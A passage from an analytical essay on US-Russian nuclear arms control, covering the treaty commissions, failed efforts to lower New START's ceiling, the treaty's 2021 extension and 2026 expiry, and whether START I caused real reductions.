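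| 4 | 21 September 2012 | Seals on the containers for radiation detectors | No |
| 5 | 28 February 2014 | Measuring the cover over Trident II warheads | No |
| 6 | 20 October 2015 | Timing of the yearly discussion of telemetry | Yes |
| 7 | 11 April 2017 | American neutron detectors and access to detectors | Yes |
| 8 | 24 October 2017 | Dates for exchanging data in 2018 | Yes |

Most of this work was very detailed. The third agreement lists the American playback equipment that Russia could buy, including a keyboard, a mouse and two cables. Somebody has to settle even matters this small, because they can stop an inspection or make a recording useless.

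In the eighth agreement, the two sides moved the end of that winter's regular data period from 28 February 2018 to 5 February, the day the treaty's ceilings took effect. They did this so that each would have to declare its forces as they stood on the day of the deadline, rather than more than three weeks later.

Much less is known about disputes. The most prominent was Russia's complaint about converted Trident tubes and B-52H bombers, which the BCC discussed but did not resolve. The United States also raised questions about Russian conduct, but in private. In April 2021 the State Department certified that Russia had been in compliance at the end of 2020.

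Even routine sessions left little public record. The State Department gave no details of the March and April 2017 session, but the date of the seventh agreement shows that the delegations spent part of it on neutron detectors. But the BCC kept meeting despite the crisis over Ukraine, and had held 14 sessions by February 2018, two for each year of the treaty.

### The earlier commissions

START I's Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission (JCIC) had much the same powers. It agreed on extra ways to confirm the size of a submarine-launched missile's first stage, on notifications for rescheduled activities, and on letting diplomats meet arriving inspectors. None of these agreements changed what either side could deploy.

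After the Lisbon Protocol, START I's commission, the JCIC, had five members and met when one of them requested a session. The United States and at least one other member had to agree on a date no later than 30 days after the one proposed in the request. New START had a simpler arrangement, with two regular BCC sessions a year, so neither side had to make a complaint to get a meeting.

SORT's Bilateral Implementation Commission was supposed to meet as often as the BCC, but it could do far less. A commission can improve a procedure for counting warheads under a cover only if the treaty establishes which warheads to count, and SORT did not.

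### Did the commissions help with the next treaty?

A standing commission might make further reductions easier by keeping a treaty's definitions up to date, so that negotiators don't have to start from scratch, and by training officials who go on to negotiate the next treaty.

The BCC's record only partly supports the first idea. Its published agreements updated procedures and equipment lists, but none of them redefined a weapon or changed how the two sides counted one, though the commission may have clarified some definitions in private. Not every new weapon required a new rule, either. In November 2019 Russia showed American inspectors Avangard, a hypersonic glider carried by an ICBM, at an ordinary treaty exhibition.

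The evidence for the training argument is weaker still. The JCIC was available throughout START I's 15 years in force, yet Linton Brooks thought that by 2009 the American government had lost most of its skill at negotiating such treaties. Officials who settle how to reschedule a notification get little practice in bargaining over ceilings, so this loss isn't surprising. Commission work may still have given them technical knowledge and contacts on the other side, but there is little public evidence that it trained the next treaty's negotiators.

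The case that inspections helped is stronger. The Congressional Research Service argues that the United States accepted looser rules for mobile missiles in New START partly because it had counted Russia's missiles in and out of service for 15 years. Without that record, American negotiators would have found it harder to give up monitoring at Votkinsk, which Russia badly wanted to end. The 2014 agreement on Trident covers also reused a demonstration the two sides had held under START I.

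A working commission did not lead to a lower ceiling by itself. The JCIC was available while START II was awaiting ratification in the Duma, and the BCC met regularly for nine years without a new treaty following. SORT's commission had almost nothing to administer, but New START still followed SORT. Three commissions are too few to prove much, but their record suggests that a commission could make the next step easier to negotiate if both governments already wanted it.

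## Why no lower ceiling followed, 2010 to 2020

In his *Remarks on Signing the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (2010), Obama called New START "just one step on a longer journey" towards deeper cuts, and said he hoped to discuss shorter-range weapons and stored warheads with Russia next. The treaty's Bilateral Consultative Commission couldn't lower the ceiling, so further cuts needed a new treaty or at least an informal understanding. By 2020 the two governments had agreed on neither.

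### The Berlin offer

After the Senate approved New START, Obama ordered a review of how many nuclear weapons the United States needed. He announced the result in Berlin on 19 June 2013. According to the White House's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Strategy of the United States* (2013), the country could safely cut its deployed strategic weapons by up to one-third from New START's level, and it intended to seek negotiated cuts with Russia.

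A full one-third cut would have lowered the ceiling from 1,550 warheads to about 1,033. The totals for March 2013 were 1,654 American and 1,480 Russian warheads, according to *Russia and President Obama's disarmament initiative* (2013), from the Warsaw research institute OSW. The United States would therefore have had to take about 620 warheads off its missiles and bombers, and Russia about 450. The cut would not in itself have destroyed any of them, as the Federation of American Scientists noted in *New Nuclear Weapons Employment Guidance Puts Obama's Fingerprint on Nuclear Weapons Policy*.

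Russian officials responded coolly to Obama's 2013 proposal for further nuclear cuts. On the first day, Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Rogozin asked how Russia could take the idea seriously while the United States was developing its missile defences, as AFP's *Moscow gives Obama's nuclear cuts proposal cool reception* (2013) reported. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said the next day that any further cuts would have to take account of missile defence and new non-nuclear weapons, and that other nuclear powers would have to join the talks. His deputy, Sergei Ryabkov, promised to study the offer but said weapons in space also had to be considered. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Obama's Nuclear Cuts Initiative Meets Frosty Response in Moscow*, Russia also wanted both sides to finish their New START reductions first, which would have meant waiting until 2018.

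OSW concluded that Russia did not want fewer weapons and was interested in talks mainly as a way to restrain American missile defence.

### Missile defence

Russia and NATO agreed in 2010 to cooperate on missile defence in Europe. RIA Novosti's *Moscow Links More Nuclear Cuts to Missile Defense* (2013) reports that the talks failed partly because Russia demanded a legal guarantee that the system would not weaken its nuclear deterrent. Brookings' *Moscow should stop stonewalling on arms cuts* (July 2013) argues that the Kremlin knew the Senate would never approve such a guarantee. It adds that in 2017 the United States would have at most 44 interceptors able to engage a long-range missile's warhead, compared with 1,550 Russian warheads.

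That comparison is a little unfair to Russia, whose planners worry about how many warheads would survive an American first strike. Suppose one in ten survived and every American interceptor destroyed one of them. The interceptors would stop

44 ÷ 155 = 28 percent under a ceiling of 1,550, and

44 ÷ 103 = 43 percent under a ceiling of 1,033.

Even in the second case, 59 warheads would get through, and real interceptors often miss. The defences of 2013 were therefore a poor reason to refuse a cut, though a much larger system would have justified refusing. No agreement had prevented the United States from building such a system since the ABM Treaty ended.

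The timing also suggests that missile defence was not the only obstacle. In March 2013 the Pentagon cancelled the part of its European plan that Russia had protested most, and in April American officials proposed an agreement to share information about missile defences. Neither step improved Moscow's answer in June. Lavrov said the system was still global, and Russian officials began to put more weight on bringing in other nuclear powers. Brookings called this a new pretext. That may be too strong, since a government can have several real objections, but resolving the dispute over missile defence would probably not have been enough to secure a lower ceiling.

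### Conventional weapons that could hit silos

Russia also feared that the United States could attack its nuclear forces without using nuclear weapons. In December 2013 President Putin said that precise non-nuclear weapons, combined with missile defences, could negate every earlier agreement on strategic arms. Pfeifer (2013), writing in the Moscow Times, took him to mean Prompt Global Strike, an American plan for non-nuclear weapons that could quickly hit a target anywhere in the world.

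New START counted conventional warheads on the long-range missiles it limited, but not conventional cruise missiles. America's four converted submarines could carry 616 of these cruise missiles, while Russia had only 492 deployed delivery vehicles in March 2013. But cruise missiles are slow, and a conventional warhead would have trouble destroying a hardened silo. So, as with missile defence, Russia had more reason to fear what the United States might build later than what it already had.

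### Russia's shorter-range weapons

Obama had promised the Senate he would seek talks on shorter-range nuclear weapons by February 2012. *Next Steps in Nuclear Arms Control with Russia* (Woolf, 2013), a report to Congress dated the day of the Berlin speech, found that formal negotiations on further cuts had still not begun. Woolf named the American interest in shorter-range weapons and the Russian interest in missile defence as two of the reasons.

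Russia had many more of these weapons, so an equal ceiling would have required it to make larger cuts. It also relied on them to make up for a weaker conventional army. In exchange for accepting a ceiling, it would have wanted something valuable, most obviously a limit on American missile defences. But the Senate's terms kept missile defence out of these talks, so the senators were asking Russia for a large concession while ruling out what Russia would most likely have wanted in return.

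This demand outlasted the Obama administration. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* (2026), Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START, still called limits on these weapons the top American priority.

### Britain, France and China

Yuri Ushakov, Putin's foreign policy adviser, said in June 2013 that the situation had changed since the 1960s and 1970s, when only two countries negotiated about nuclear arms. Lavrov argued that further cuts would bring Russia and the United States down to levels "comparable" with those of other nuclear powers. Russia had a particular grievance about Britain, whose submarines carry American-made Trident missiles. OSW reports that Moscow thought a limit on the two largest arsenals should take British weapons into account.

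Lavrov was exaggerating. Woolf gives estimates of about 300 French warheads, 240 Chinese and 160 British. Even after a cut to 1,033, Russia would have had more deployed strategic warheads than the other three countries combined, and it had thousands more in storage. Brookings concluded there was room for at least one more bilateral step, and suggested asking the other three not to expand their arsenals while the United States and Russia reduced theirs.

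The growth of China's arsenal since then makes the Russian objection look stronger. Good Authority's *As New START expires, what's next?* (2026) projects that China will have more than 1,000 deployed strategic weapons by 2030. The two governments had also partly switched positions by 2020, when Washington wanted China in the next agreement but rejected Russia's suggestion of including Britain and France.

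### The INF Treaty and Crimea

On the day of the Berlin speech, Putin also questioned the Soviet decision to sign the INF Treaty, noting that other states were now building intermediate-range missiles of the kind it had banned. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty, and some Republicans in Congress argued for leaving New START in response. The INF Treaty ended in August 2019, when the United States withdrew. The INF dispute must have made another Senate vote on arms control harder to win, but it became public a year after Russia had turned down the Berlin offer.

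The timing counts just as much against the view that Crimea caused the stall, since Russia seized it eight months after the speech. In *Obama seeks further cuts to U.S., Russia nuclear arsenals* (2013), the Los Angeles Times already thought Russian agreement unlikely because of the mounting tension with Moscow. Arbatov (2015), a Duma deputy during the START II debates, agrees in *An Unnoticed Crisis* that the trouble began earlier. He thinks arms control lost its central place in world politics after the Cold War, and that the two governments then neglected it for a decade while relations were good. He sees no direct connection between the crisis in Ukraine and the one in arms control, though each made the other worse.

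Crimea probably did end any chance of a new treaty under Obama, although inspections under New START continued.

### New missiles

Both countries were replacing old weapons and might not have wanted to scrap the new ones. For the United States, this was less of an obstacle to a lower warhead ceiling than it seems. Woolf (2013), in *U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces*, describes plans to reduce the number of warheads while developing new delivery systems over the next 20 to 30 years. Under a ceiling of 1,033, after subtracting one warhead for each of the 400 ICBMs and 60 bombers in the Pentagon's 2014 plan, its 240 submarine missiles could have carried an average of

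(1,033 − 400 − 60) ÷ 240 = 2.4 warheads.

The United States could have met the lower ceiling without giving up a single missile, submarine or bomber.

Russia's programme mattered more, because it reduced Russia's interest in a lower ceiling. In the late 1990s Russia could not afford to match the United States at START II's ceiling of 3,500 warheads, so it had good reason to seek a lower one. By 2013 it had 1,480 warheads and was deploying new missiles that carried several each, the Yars on land and the Bulava on submarines. It could match the United States at 1,550 fairly cheaply and no longer needed a further cut to keep parity.

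### What gets harder at lower ceilings

The quarrels over the INF Treaty, Crimea and missile defence in Europe were specific to the relationship between the United States and Russia. Other rivals who agreed to lower a ceiling might not have such quarrels, but they would still face some of the same difficulties, which grow as the permitted total shrinks.

As the ceiling falls, weapons outside it become a larger share of the arsenal if the surplus is stored. Brookings cites estimates of about 4,500 warheads in each country's stockpile, excluding retired ones. If 1,550 of these are deployed, the other 2,950 are outside the ceiling, or 1.9 for every warhead under it. Lowering the ceiling to 1,000 and storing the surplus would raise the number outside to 3,500, or 3.5 for every warhead under it. These figures are approximate because New START counts each bomber as one warhead. A country can put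 many of its stored warheads back on missiles, so each cut makes the ceiling a weaker limit on what it could deploy in a crisis.

Brookings proposed limiting each side to 2,000 to 2,500 warheads of every kind, including those in storage, with no more than 1,000 deployed strategic warheads. That would address most of the problem, but inspectors would have to count stored warheads, which no START treaty allowed.

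Hidden weapons and other countries' weapons also matter more as ceilings fall. The table compares falling ceilings with 200 warheads that one side has secretly deployed and with the roughly 700 that Britain, France and China together had in 2013.

| Ceiling | 200 hidden warheads, as a share of the ceiling | 700 British, French and Chinese warheads, as a share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 (START I) | 3 percent | 12 percent |
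| 1,550 (New START) | 13 percent | 45 percent |
| 500 (hypothetical) | 40 percent | 140 percent |

American intelligence agencies reportedly thought that Russia could exceed SORT's limit by a few hundred warheads without being caught, so 200 extra warheads is a realistic figure for cheating under START I. A country that cheated by that much would have had 6,200 warheads against its rival's 6,000, which hardly matters. Under a ceiling of 500, the same 200 would give it 700 against 500, a 40 percent advantage.

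The danger from those extra 200 warheads depends on what they could hit. At two per silo, they could destroy 100 silos, but they couldn't destroy submarines that the attacker can't find, so a country with most of its 500 warheads at sea could still retaliate. The percentages in the table therefore exaggerate the military danger of cheating, although they would probably still alarm a parliament asked to approve a ceiling of 500. For this reason, lower ceilings need better verification. The same would be true of a falling compute cap, because a hidden data centre gives a larger advantage when everyone else is allowed less computation.

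### Politics or a floor?

Perhaps the steps stopped because both countries had reached the smallest force that their war plans allowed. The American review is evidence of such a floor. It required the Pentagon to maintain "significant counterforce capabilities" (forces for attacking an enemy's nuclear weapons) and rejected "minimum deterrence", a strategy that needs far fewer warheads. The Federation of American Scientists considered this the clearest sign that Cold War thinking had survived. *U.S. Nuclear Force Structure and Deep Reductions* (Oelrich, 2013) likewise argued that significant cuts would require a new attitude to what nuclear weapons are for.

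But the same review put the American floor at roughly 1,000 to 1,100 warheads, well below the treaty's ceiling. A floor based on counterforce also changes with the number of targets. An American planner who assigns two warheads to each silo needs 200 fewer if Russia destroys 100 of its silos, and may want 200 more if China builds 100.

The United States could have made the cut alone. *Disarm Now, Ask Questions Later* (Spring 2013), a hostile analysis from the Heritage Foundation, says that the review allowed for this but preferred a negotiated agreement. Woolf explains that a president can make unilateral or informal parallel cuts without congressional approval, as George H. W. Bush did with shorter-range weapons in 1991. Some officials and analysts wanted Obama to try parallel cuts with Russia. But Senator Jeff Sessions had already pressed Chuck Hagel, Obama's nominee for defence secretary,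 to promise that any further reductions would come by treaty, and Congress could have withheld the money for informal ones. Obama had a military case for going lower, but he lacked a Russian partner and enough support in Congress.

Russia's minimum is harder to identify because Russia published no comparable review. Putin had spoken in 2001 of going down to 1,500 warheads, and New START's ceiling of 1,550 was close to that, so Russia may have reached the number it wanted. Yet its conditions in 2013 were mostly about American weapons and other countries' arsenals, which suggests that its minimum was partly negotiable. Politics seems the better explanation for why the ceiling did not fall from 1,550 to about 1,000. Below 1,000, American war plans would probably have stopped the cuts even if relations with Russia had been good.

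## The extension of 2021 and the expiry of 2026

New START's ceiling was due to expire with the treaty's ten-year term on 5 February 2021, and the two governments had failed to agree on a lower one.

### What an end date does to a ratchet

All three of the treaties that took effect had an end date, but their rules on extension differed.

| Treaty | Term | Extension by agreement | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
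| START I | 15 years | Successive periods of five years | Expired in December 2009 without an extension |
| SORT | Until 31 December 2012 | Allowed, with no length set | New START replaced it in February 2011 |
| New START | 10 years | At most five years | Extended once, expired on 5 February 2026 |

START I could be renewed indefinitely, but in 2009 neither Washington nor Moscow wanted five more years of its rules, so they let it expire before New START was ready. New START could last at most 15 years.

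An end date forces governments to negotiate again, and each new negotiation is a chance to agree on a lower number. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START, thinks START I's expiry date helped her in 2009. But if the new negotiation fails, the old ceiling disappears. As the date approaches, the government that cares less about the ceiling can also demand something just for keeping it. Negotiators may then spend all the remaining time saving the old number and never get to a lower one.

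The alternative is a treaty with no end date, such as the ABM Treaty or the INF Treaty, which lasts until a party withdraws. Each of those two lasted about 30 years, twice as long as START I or New START, and ended when the United States withdrew. Two cases don't prove much, but the difference has a plausible explanation. A government has to announce and defend a decision to withdraw, whereas a treaty with an end date lapses if nobody does anything.

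### The talks of 2020

President Donald Trump's administration wanted the next agreement to include China and to cover every kind of Russian warhead. The administration held few constructive arms control talks with Russia in its first three years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. In June 2020, Trump's envoy, Marshall Billingslea, met Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov in Vienna. China had refused a US invitation, so the Americans put Chinese flags in front of the empty seats, and Billingslea published a photograph. The next month, a Chinese official said China would gladly join the talks once the United States reduced its arsenal to China's level.

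By the autumn the Americans had stopped insisting that China join at once. They offered a short extension if Russia would freeze its total number of warheads, including stored and shorter-range ones, and accept new verification of the freeze. On 16 October President Putin proposed a one-year extension with no conditions, which the White House called a "non-starter". Four days later the Russian Foreign Ministry said it would also accept a one-year freeze on all warheads, provided the United States asked for nothing more. The United States still wanted verification, and the two sides had not reached agreement when Trump lost the November election.

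Russia rejected the verification measures but had publicly accepted the freeze itself, so the Federation of American Scientists is only partly right to describe this as a Russian rejection. The Americans had good reason to hold out, because Russia had never declared its total number of warheads and the United States would not have known what number Russia was promising to stay under. Checking the freeze would have meant counting warheads in storage, and only 15 weeks remained to work out how.

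### Five more years at 1,550

President Joe Biden took office on 20 January 2021, 16 days before the treaty was due to expire. He and Putin agreed by telephone on 26 January to extend it for the full five years. The United States needed only an exchange of diplomatic notes, because the Senate had approved the extension clause in 2010 along with the rest of the treaty. Russia needed a law, which both houses of its parliament passed on 27 January and Putin signed two days later. The extension took effect on 3 February.

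The extension was quick only because it left the warhead limit unchanged. The extension clause let the two governments change only the treaty's end date. Lowering the limit of 1,550 warheads would have required a new Senate vote. Democrats and their allies held 50 seats, so Biden would have needed 17 Republicans, eight more than Obama had needed in December 2010. Russia would also have wanted something in return, probably on missile defence, and the two governments could not have settled that in two weeks. Biden planned to keep the existing limit first and use the extra years to negotiate the next one.

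Critics thought Biden had given away his leverage, and some members of the House Armed Services Committee later called the extension "naive". They had a point, because Russia wanted the extension too and Biden agreed to the longest one the treaty allowed without getting anything else. A one-year extension would have kept up the pressure on both sides.

A one-year extension would have run out on 5 February 2022, 19 days before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The two governments had started a "strategic stability dialogue" in 2021 to prepare for further arms control, and held three meetings. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), the United States broke it off after the invasion. The two governments were unlikely to have finished a new treaty by February 2022, so a shorter extension would probably have ended the limits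 several years earlier.

### From paused inspections to suspension

The extension preserved the ceiling, but the system for checking it was already breaking down. The two sides had stopped inspections by agreement in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and never resumed them. In August 2022 Russia formally barred American inspectors from its sites, arguing that Western sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors from working in the United States. The treaty's commission, the BCC, was due to meet in Cairo from 29 November, but Russia postponed the session the day before, and the BCC did not meet again.

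In February 2023 Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in New START, citing American support for Ukraine. Russia promised to respect the limits on warheads and launchers, but stopped sending data and notifications. It would return only if the United States ended its support for Ukraine, and it wanted future arms control talks to include Britain and France. New START had no provision for suspension, and the United States called the move unlawful. NTI reports that the United States responded with countermeasures, withholding its own data and refusing Russian inspections.

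The United States meant its countermeasures to show that Russia could not keep the treaty's benefits while denying them to the other side. But they gave Russia little reason to change its mind, since it had already decided to do without the information the treaty provided. They also made American forces harder for Russia to assess, which increased the risk that each side would plan for the worst.

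American officials could still watch Russian missiles and submarines by satellite, and they detected no large-scale breach of the limits. Warheads were harder to count, and for three years running the State Department reported that it could not confirm that Russia was within the warhead limit. Its 2024 report estimated that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" for part of the year. Inspections might have shown whether this had happened, but there were none for almost six of the treaty's 15 years.

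### Putin's offer and the last day

On 22 September 2025, Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for one year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The offer did not include verification. The treaty could not be extended a second time, as The Moscow Times pointed out, so only a new agreement or a voluntary promise could preserve its limits.

Trump, who had returned to the presidency in January, said in October that this sounded "like a good idea", but his government never formally replied. In January 2026 he told the New York Times, "If it expires, it expires," and promised a better agreement. On 4 February his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said it was impossible to do anything that left out China, according to *New START* (Sobhan, 2026), a report for the German broadcaster DW. The treaty expired at midnight GMT that night.

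The best reason to refuse the offer was that it would have been hard to hold Russia to it. In the podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over*, arms control specialists Lewis and Stein (2026) noted that Putin was offering the treaty's numbers without its definitions. Their example was the Oreshnik, a missile that Russia treats as intermediate-range but that Lewis thinks belongs under New START's limits. Without agreed definitions or a BCC, each side could decide for itself which weapons counted, much as it could under SORT.

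Even so, the United States would have given up very little by accepting the offer, which was voluntary, would have lasted a year, and could have been dropped at any time. Podvig told The Moscow Times that Washington could have kept the limits for another year and sought a deal with China at the same time. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, argued that letting the limits lapse could backfire, because China would speed up its own build-up if the United States and Russia deployed more warheads. Rubio's concern about China was a reason to want a broader treaty later, but it did little to justify giving up the existing limits before there was anything to replace them.

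Putin suspended New START in 2023 but did not withdraw from it, and Trump let it expire in 2026. Without an end date, one of them would have had to announce a withdrawal to end the treaty, and perhaps neither would have done so. But Trump had already taken the United States out of the INF Treaty in 2019, so he might well have left New START too. Even if the treaty had survived under Russia's suspension, nobody would have been inspecting whether the two countries kept to its ceiling.

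### A six-month understanding?

On the day New START expired, Axios reported that American and Russian officials meeting in Abu Dhabi had discussed informally keeping to the treaty's limits for six months while they began new talks. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, confirmed the discussions but American officials did not. Neither president had approved the idea yet.

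Later evidence suggests that it came to nothing. On 5 August, when the six months would have been up, *How the American "Better" Became the Enemy of the Good* (2026), in the newspaper Kommersant, reported that Washington had refused to hold a dialogue. Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026) reported that in November Russia and its allies in the Collective Security Treaty Organization said they regretted that Putin's initiative "was not implemented". Both sources are Russian, and Sputnik is state-run, but Moscow would have had little reason to hide a deal it had proposed.

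Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov told the Russian parliament on 11 February that Russia would observe the limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. He thought the United States was in no hurry to exceed them. In theory, this promise could keep both forces within the limits for years without any agreement. But Russia no longer receives American data, so it would have to estimate whether the United States had exceeded the limits, and a wrong estimate could end the restraint on both sides.

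### Three governments with incompatible conditions

The day after the treaty expired, Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, said the United States wanted a new treaty that would cover all Russian nuclear weapons, including shorter-range ones, and deal with the growth of China's arsenal. China's disarmament ambassador replied that his country would not join disarmament negotiations at this stage, because the United States and Russia should make cuts first. Russia held that arms control could not resume until the United States improved its overall policy towards Russia.

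Each government was therefore waiting for another to move. Washington and Moscow had often managed to keep nuclear talks separate from their other quarrels. The Federation of American Scientists thinks this is probably no longer possible. Ryabkov has rejected the practice since 2023, and in 2024 China broke off nuclear talks with the United States over arms sales to Taiwan.

Bringing China in would also raise a problem that the START negotiators never faced, because their two countries had forces of roughly the same size. The Pentagon puts China's stockpile in the low 600s, nearly three times its size in 2020. An equal ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads would let China more than double its entire stockpile. An equal ceiling of 600 would require the United States and Russia to cut their permitted deployed forces by

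(1,550 − 600) ÷ 1,550 = 61 percent,

which is far below the 1,000 or so that Obama's review thought the United States needed. The ceilings could instead be unequal, but then China would have to accept a permanent second place in writing. A freeze on all three arsenals would have the same effect.

American officials did not always insist on including China, either. In January Trump said he would make a deal with Russia alone, though Rubio ruled that out four weeks later. In June Ryabkov said that Moscow had noticed some American signals about possible two-way talks, but that no dialogue was under way (Rossiyskaya Gazeta, *Ryabkov*, 2026).

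### The Shenzhen summit

Officials from the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty met in New York in the week of 5 October, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). These powers have met like this since 2010 without agreeing on any limits. American officials also told the Wall Street Journal that they had been talking quietly with China about its arsenal and an alleged Chinese nuclear test in 2020.

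On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China, for the first summit of the three countries' leaders. Their declaration, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points, and only the last concerns nuclear weapons. That point repeats that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, but it has no timetable and does not mention limits. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

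There were two small signs of movement. Xi's published remarks did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first, although the omission may mean nothing. And Trump told Fox News that China had asked whether the United States would cut its arsenal by 2,000 weapons if China halted its build-up. If his account is accurate, China has at least suggested terms for a halt. The United States has about 5,177 warheads, so after such a cut it would still have roughly five times as many as China. Trump said that the cut would be hard for him.

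When reporters asked Ryabkov about the summit the next day, he said that the declaration could become a starting point but that there was no reason to expect formal talks soon, whether between two countries or three (Interfax, *Ryabkov Sees No Grounds for an Early Resumption of Dialogue on Nuclear Arms*). He added that Russia would not discuss nuclear risks apart from everything else that affects strategic stability. In December the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reported that the United States was still not negotiating with Russia or China.

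## Did the treaties cause the cuts?

Between September 1990 and September 2022, the declared American force fell from 10,563 strategic warheads to 1,420, and Moscow's fell from 10,271 to 1,549. Looser counting rules explain some of the drop, but most of it was real. It is less clear how much of it the treaties caused. Both countries had ageing weapons and, after the Cold War, smaller budgets. On one view, the forces would have shrunk anyway, and the treaties only formalized the cuts.

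According to the Congressional Research Service, critics of New START made a version of this codification thesis in 2010, arguing that Russia would probably cut its forces with or without an agreement. If they were right, the treaties show little about how to persuade a government to give up something it wants to keep.

### Why good compliance proves little

The general form of the thesis comes from Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* The paper responds to scholars who had found that states usually keep their treaties with very little enforcement. Those scholars blamed most lapses on vague wording or a lack of means to comply, and concluded that punishment was largely irrelevant.

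Downs and colleagues accepted the finding but not the conclusion. Governments choose which treaties to sign, so a good compliance record may mean that the treaties were easy to keep. They imagined a school board member who wants to know whether cutting an orchestra's rehearsals by 75 percent has done any harm. She counts the mistakes at its concerts, finds very few, and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestra may have switched from Mahler to Haydn, which is easier to play.

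They therefore measure a treaty by its depth, the difference between what it requires and what a state would have done without it. If Russia would have had 1,500 warheads anyway, a ceiling of 2,200 has no depth for Russia, even if Russia fully complies. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the treaty, so they suggest using either the level at signing or a projection of the pre-treaty trend as a rough substitute.

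They also expect deeper treaties to need stronger enforcement, because the reward for cheating grows faster than the reward for cooperating. In their tariff example, the threat of two rounds of retaliation can sustain a 5 percent cut, but even permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. The same reasoning applies to missiles, though the specific numbers don't. START I required cuts of over 40 percent in accountable warheads and had no formal penalties, so either it was shallower than it looked or each side's ability to rebuild was enough to deter the other from cheating.

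### The declared forces

The table gives the forces the two sides declared. The figures in brackets add non-deployed launchers and bombers, which only New START counted separately.

| Date | Counting rules | US delivery vehicles | US warheads | Soviet or Russian delivery vehicles | Soviet or Russian warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1990 | START I | 2,246 | 10,563 | 2,500 | 10,271 |
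| December 1994 | START I | 1,838 | 8,824 | 1,956 | 9,568 |
| July 2001 | START I | 1,299 | 7,013 | 1,211 | 5,988 |
| December 2001 | START I | 1,238 | 5,949 | 1,136 | 5,518 |
| July 2009 | START I | 1,188 | 5,916 | 809 | 3,897 |
| February 2011 | New START | 882 (1,124) | 1,800 | 521 (865) | 1,537 |
| February 2018 | New START | 652 (800) | 1,350 | 527 (779) | 1,444 |
| September 2022 | New START | 659 (800) | 1,420 | 540 (759) | 1,549 |

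The Soviet column covers all four successor states until 2001. September 2022 was the last full exchange before Russia suspended the treaty.

Even figures counted under the same rules can mislead. The official *START Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* listed 5,576 American warheads in January 2009. Six months later the count was 340 higher, although the United States had ten fewer delivery vehicles. The cause seems to have been clerical. In January the United States had listed 50 empty silos as Minuteman silos, and in July it listed them as Peacekeeper silos, which counted for seven more warheads each.

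The next table compares each ceiling with the forces around the time of signing and with the levels each side already had in mind.

| Treaty | Warhead ceiling | US force | Soviet or Russian force | US plan | Russian plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| START I | 6,000 | 10,563 | 10,271 | – | – |
| SORT | 2,200 | 5,949 | 5,518 | 1,700 to 2,200 | 1,500 |
| New START | 1,550 | 1,762 | 1,741 | 1,700 to 2,200 | 1,500 |

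The force figures in the SORT row use START I's counting rules, so they are higher than SORT's own count would have been. Those in the New START row are estimates by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American research and advocacy group, using New START's rules. The plans are the ones Bush and Putin announced in 2001. START I has no entries for plans, but its depth is easy to judge because warhead numbers had been rising before it. By either substitute that Downs and colleagues suggest, START I was deep for both sides. SORT required neither side to do anything it wasn't already planning, and New START was in between.

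### START I

START I's early ceilings still support the codification thesis. When the treaty took effect in December 1994, the United States was already below every ceiling due three years later, and its 1,838 delivery vehicles were also under the 1999 ceiling. The Soviet successor states were 418 warheads above the first ceiling. By mid-1996, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, they had 8,586 warheads, which was 564 below that ceiling about 18 months before the deadline.

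Both governments had signed the treaty in 1991 and may have made some of these cuts in anticipation, but that wouldn't explain why they ran ahead of the schedule. The weapons' age is a better explanation, at least for the American cuts. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. and Russian/Soviet Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2001) shows that by July 2001 the United States had removed all but one of its 450 Minuteman IIs and all but 16 of its 192 Poseidons, two of its oldest missile types. Over the same period it added 144 Trident IIs and 20 B-2 bombers.

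The last deadline is much harder to reconcile with the thesis. In July 2001 the United States was 1,013 accountable warheads over the final ceiling, and on 5 December it was 51 under, according to the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Final Reductions* (2001). A force shrinking at its own pace would hardly lose 1,064 warheads in the five months before a deadline and then fewer than 400 in the next seven years.

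Retiring delivery vehicles explains only part of that last-minute cut. The number of American delivery vehicles fell by only 61 in those five months, and START I counted almost none of them at more than ten warheads, so retiring 61 would explain a drop of about 610 warheads at most. The United States probably got much of the rest by lowering the number of warheads counted on vehicles that stayed in service, which is easier to reverse than retiring them.

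That summer, Moscow still had to meet START I's sublimits. Russia and Ukraine together had 5,988 accountable warheads, just under the overall ceiling. But 5,362 of them were on ballistic missiles, 462 more than the treaty allowed, and Russia had 12 SS-18s too many. If START I had set only an overall ceiling, Russia could have stopped cutting there.

The SS-18 missiles are the best evidence that the treaty caused cuts that ageing did not. They account for a third of the fall in Moscow's warheads between 1990 and July 2001. Russia valued them and still declared 104 in 2009, 18 years after the treaty was signed. It presumably scrapped the oldest first, so the survivors' long service doesn't prove that the others could have lasted as long. The break-up of the Soviet Union also accounts for many of the SS-18 cuts, because Kazakhstan gave up another 104. The treaty's sublimit on heavy missiles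 therefore forced Russia to give up only about 50.

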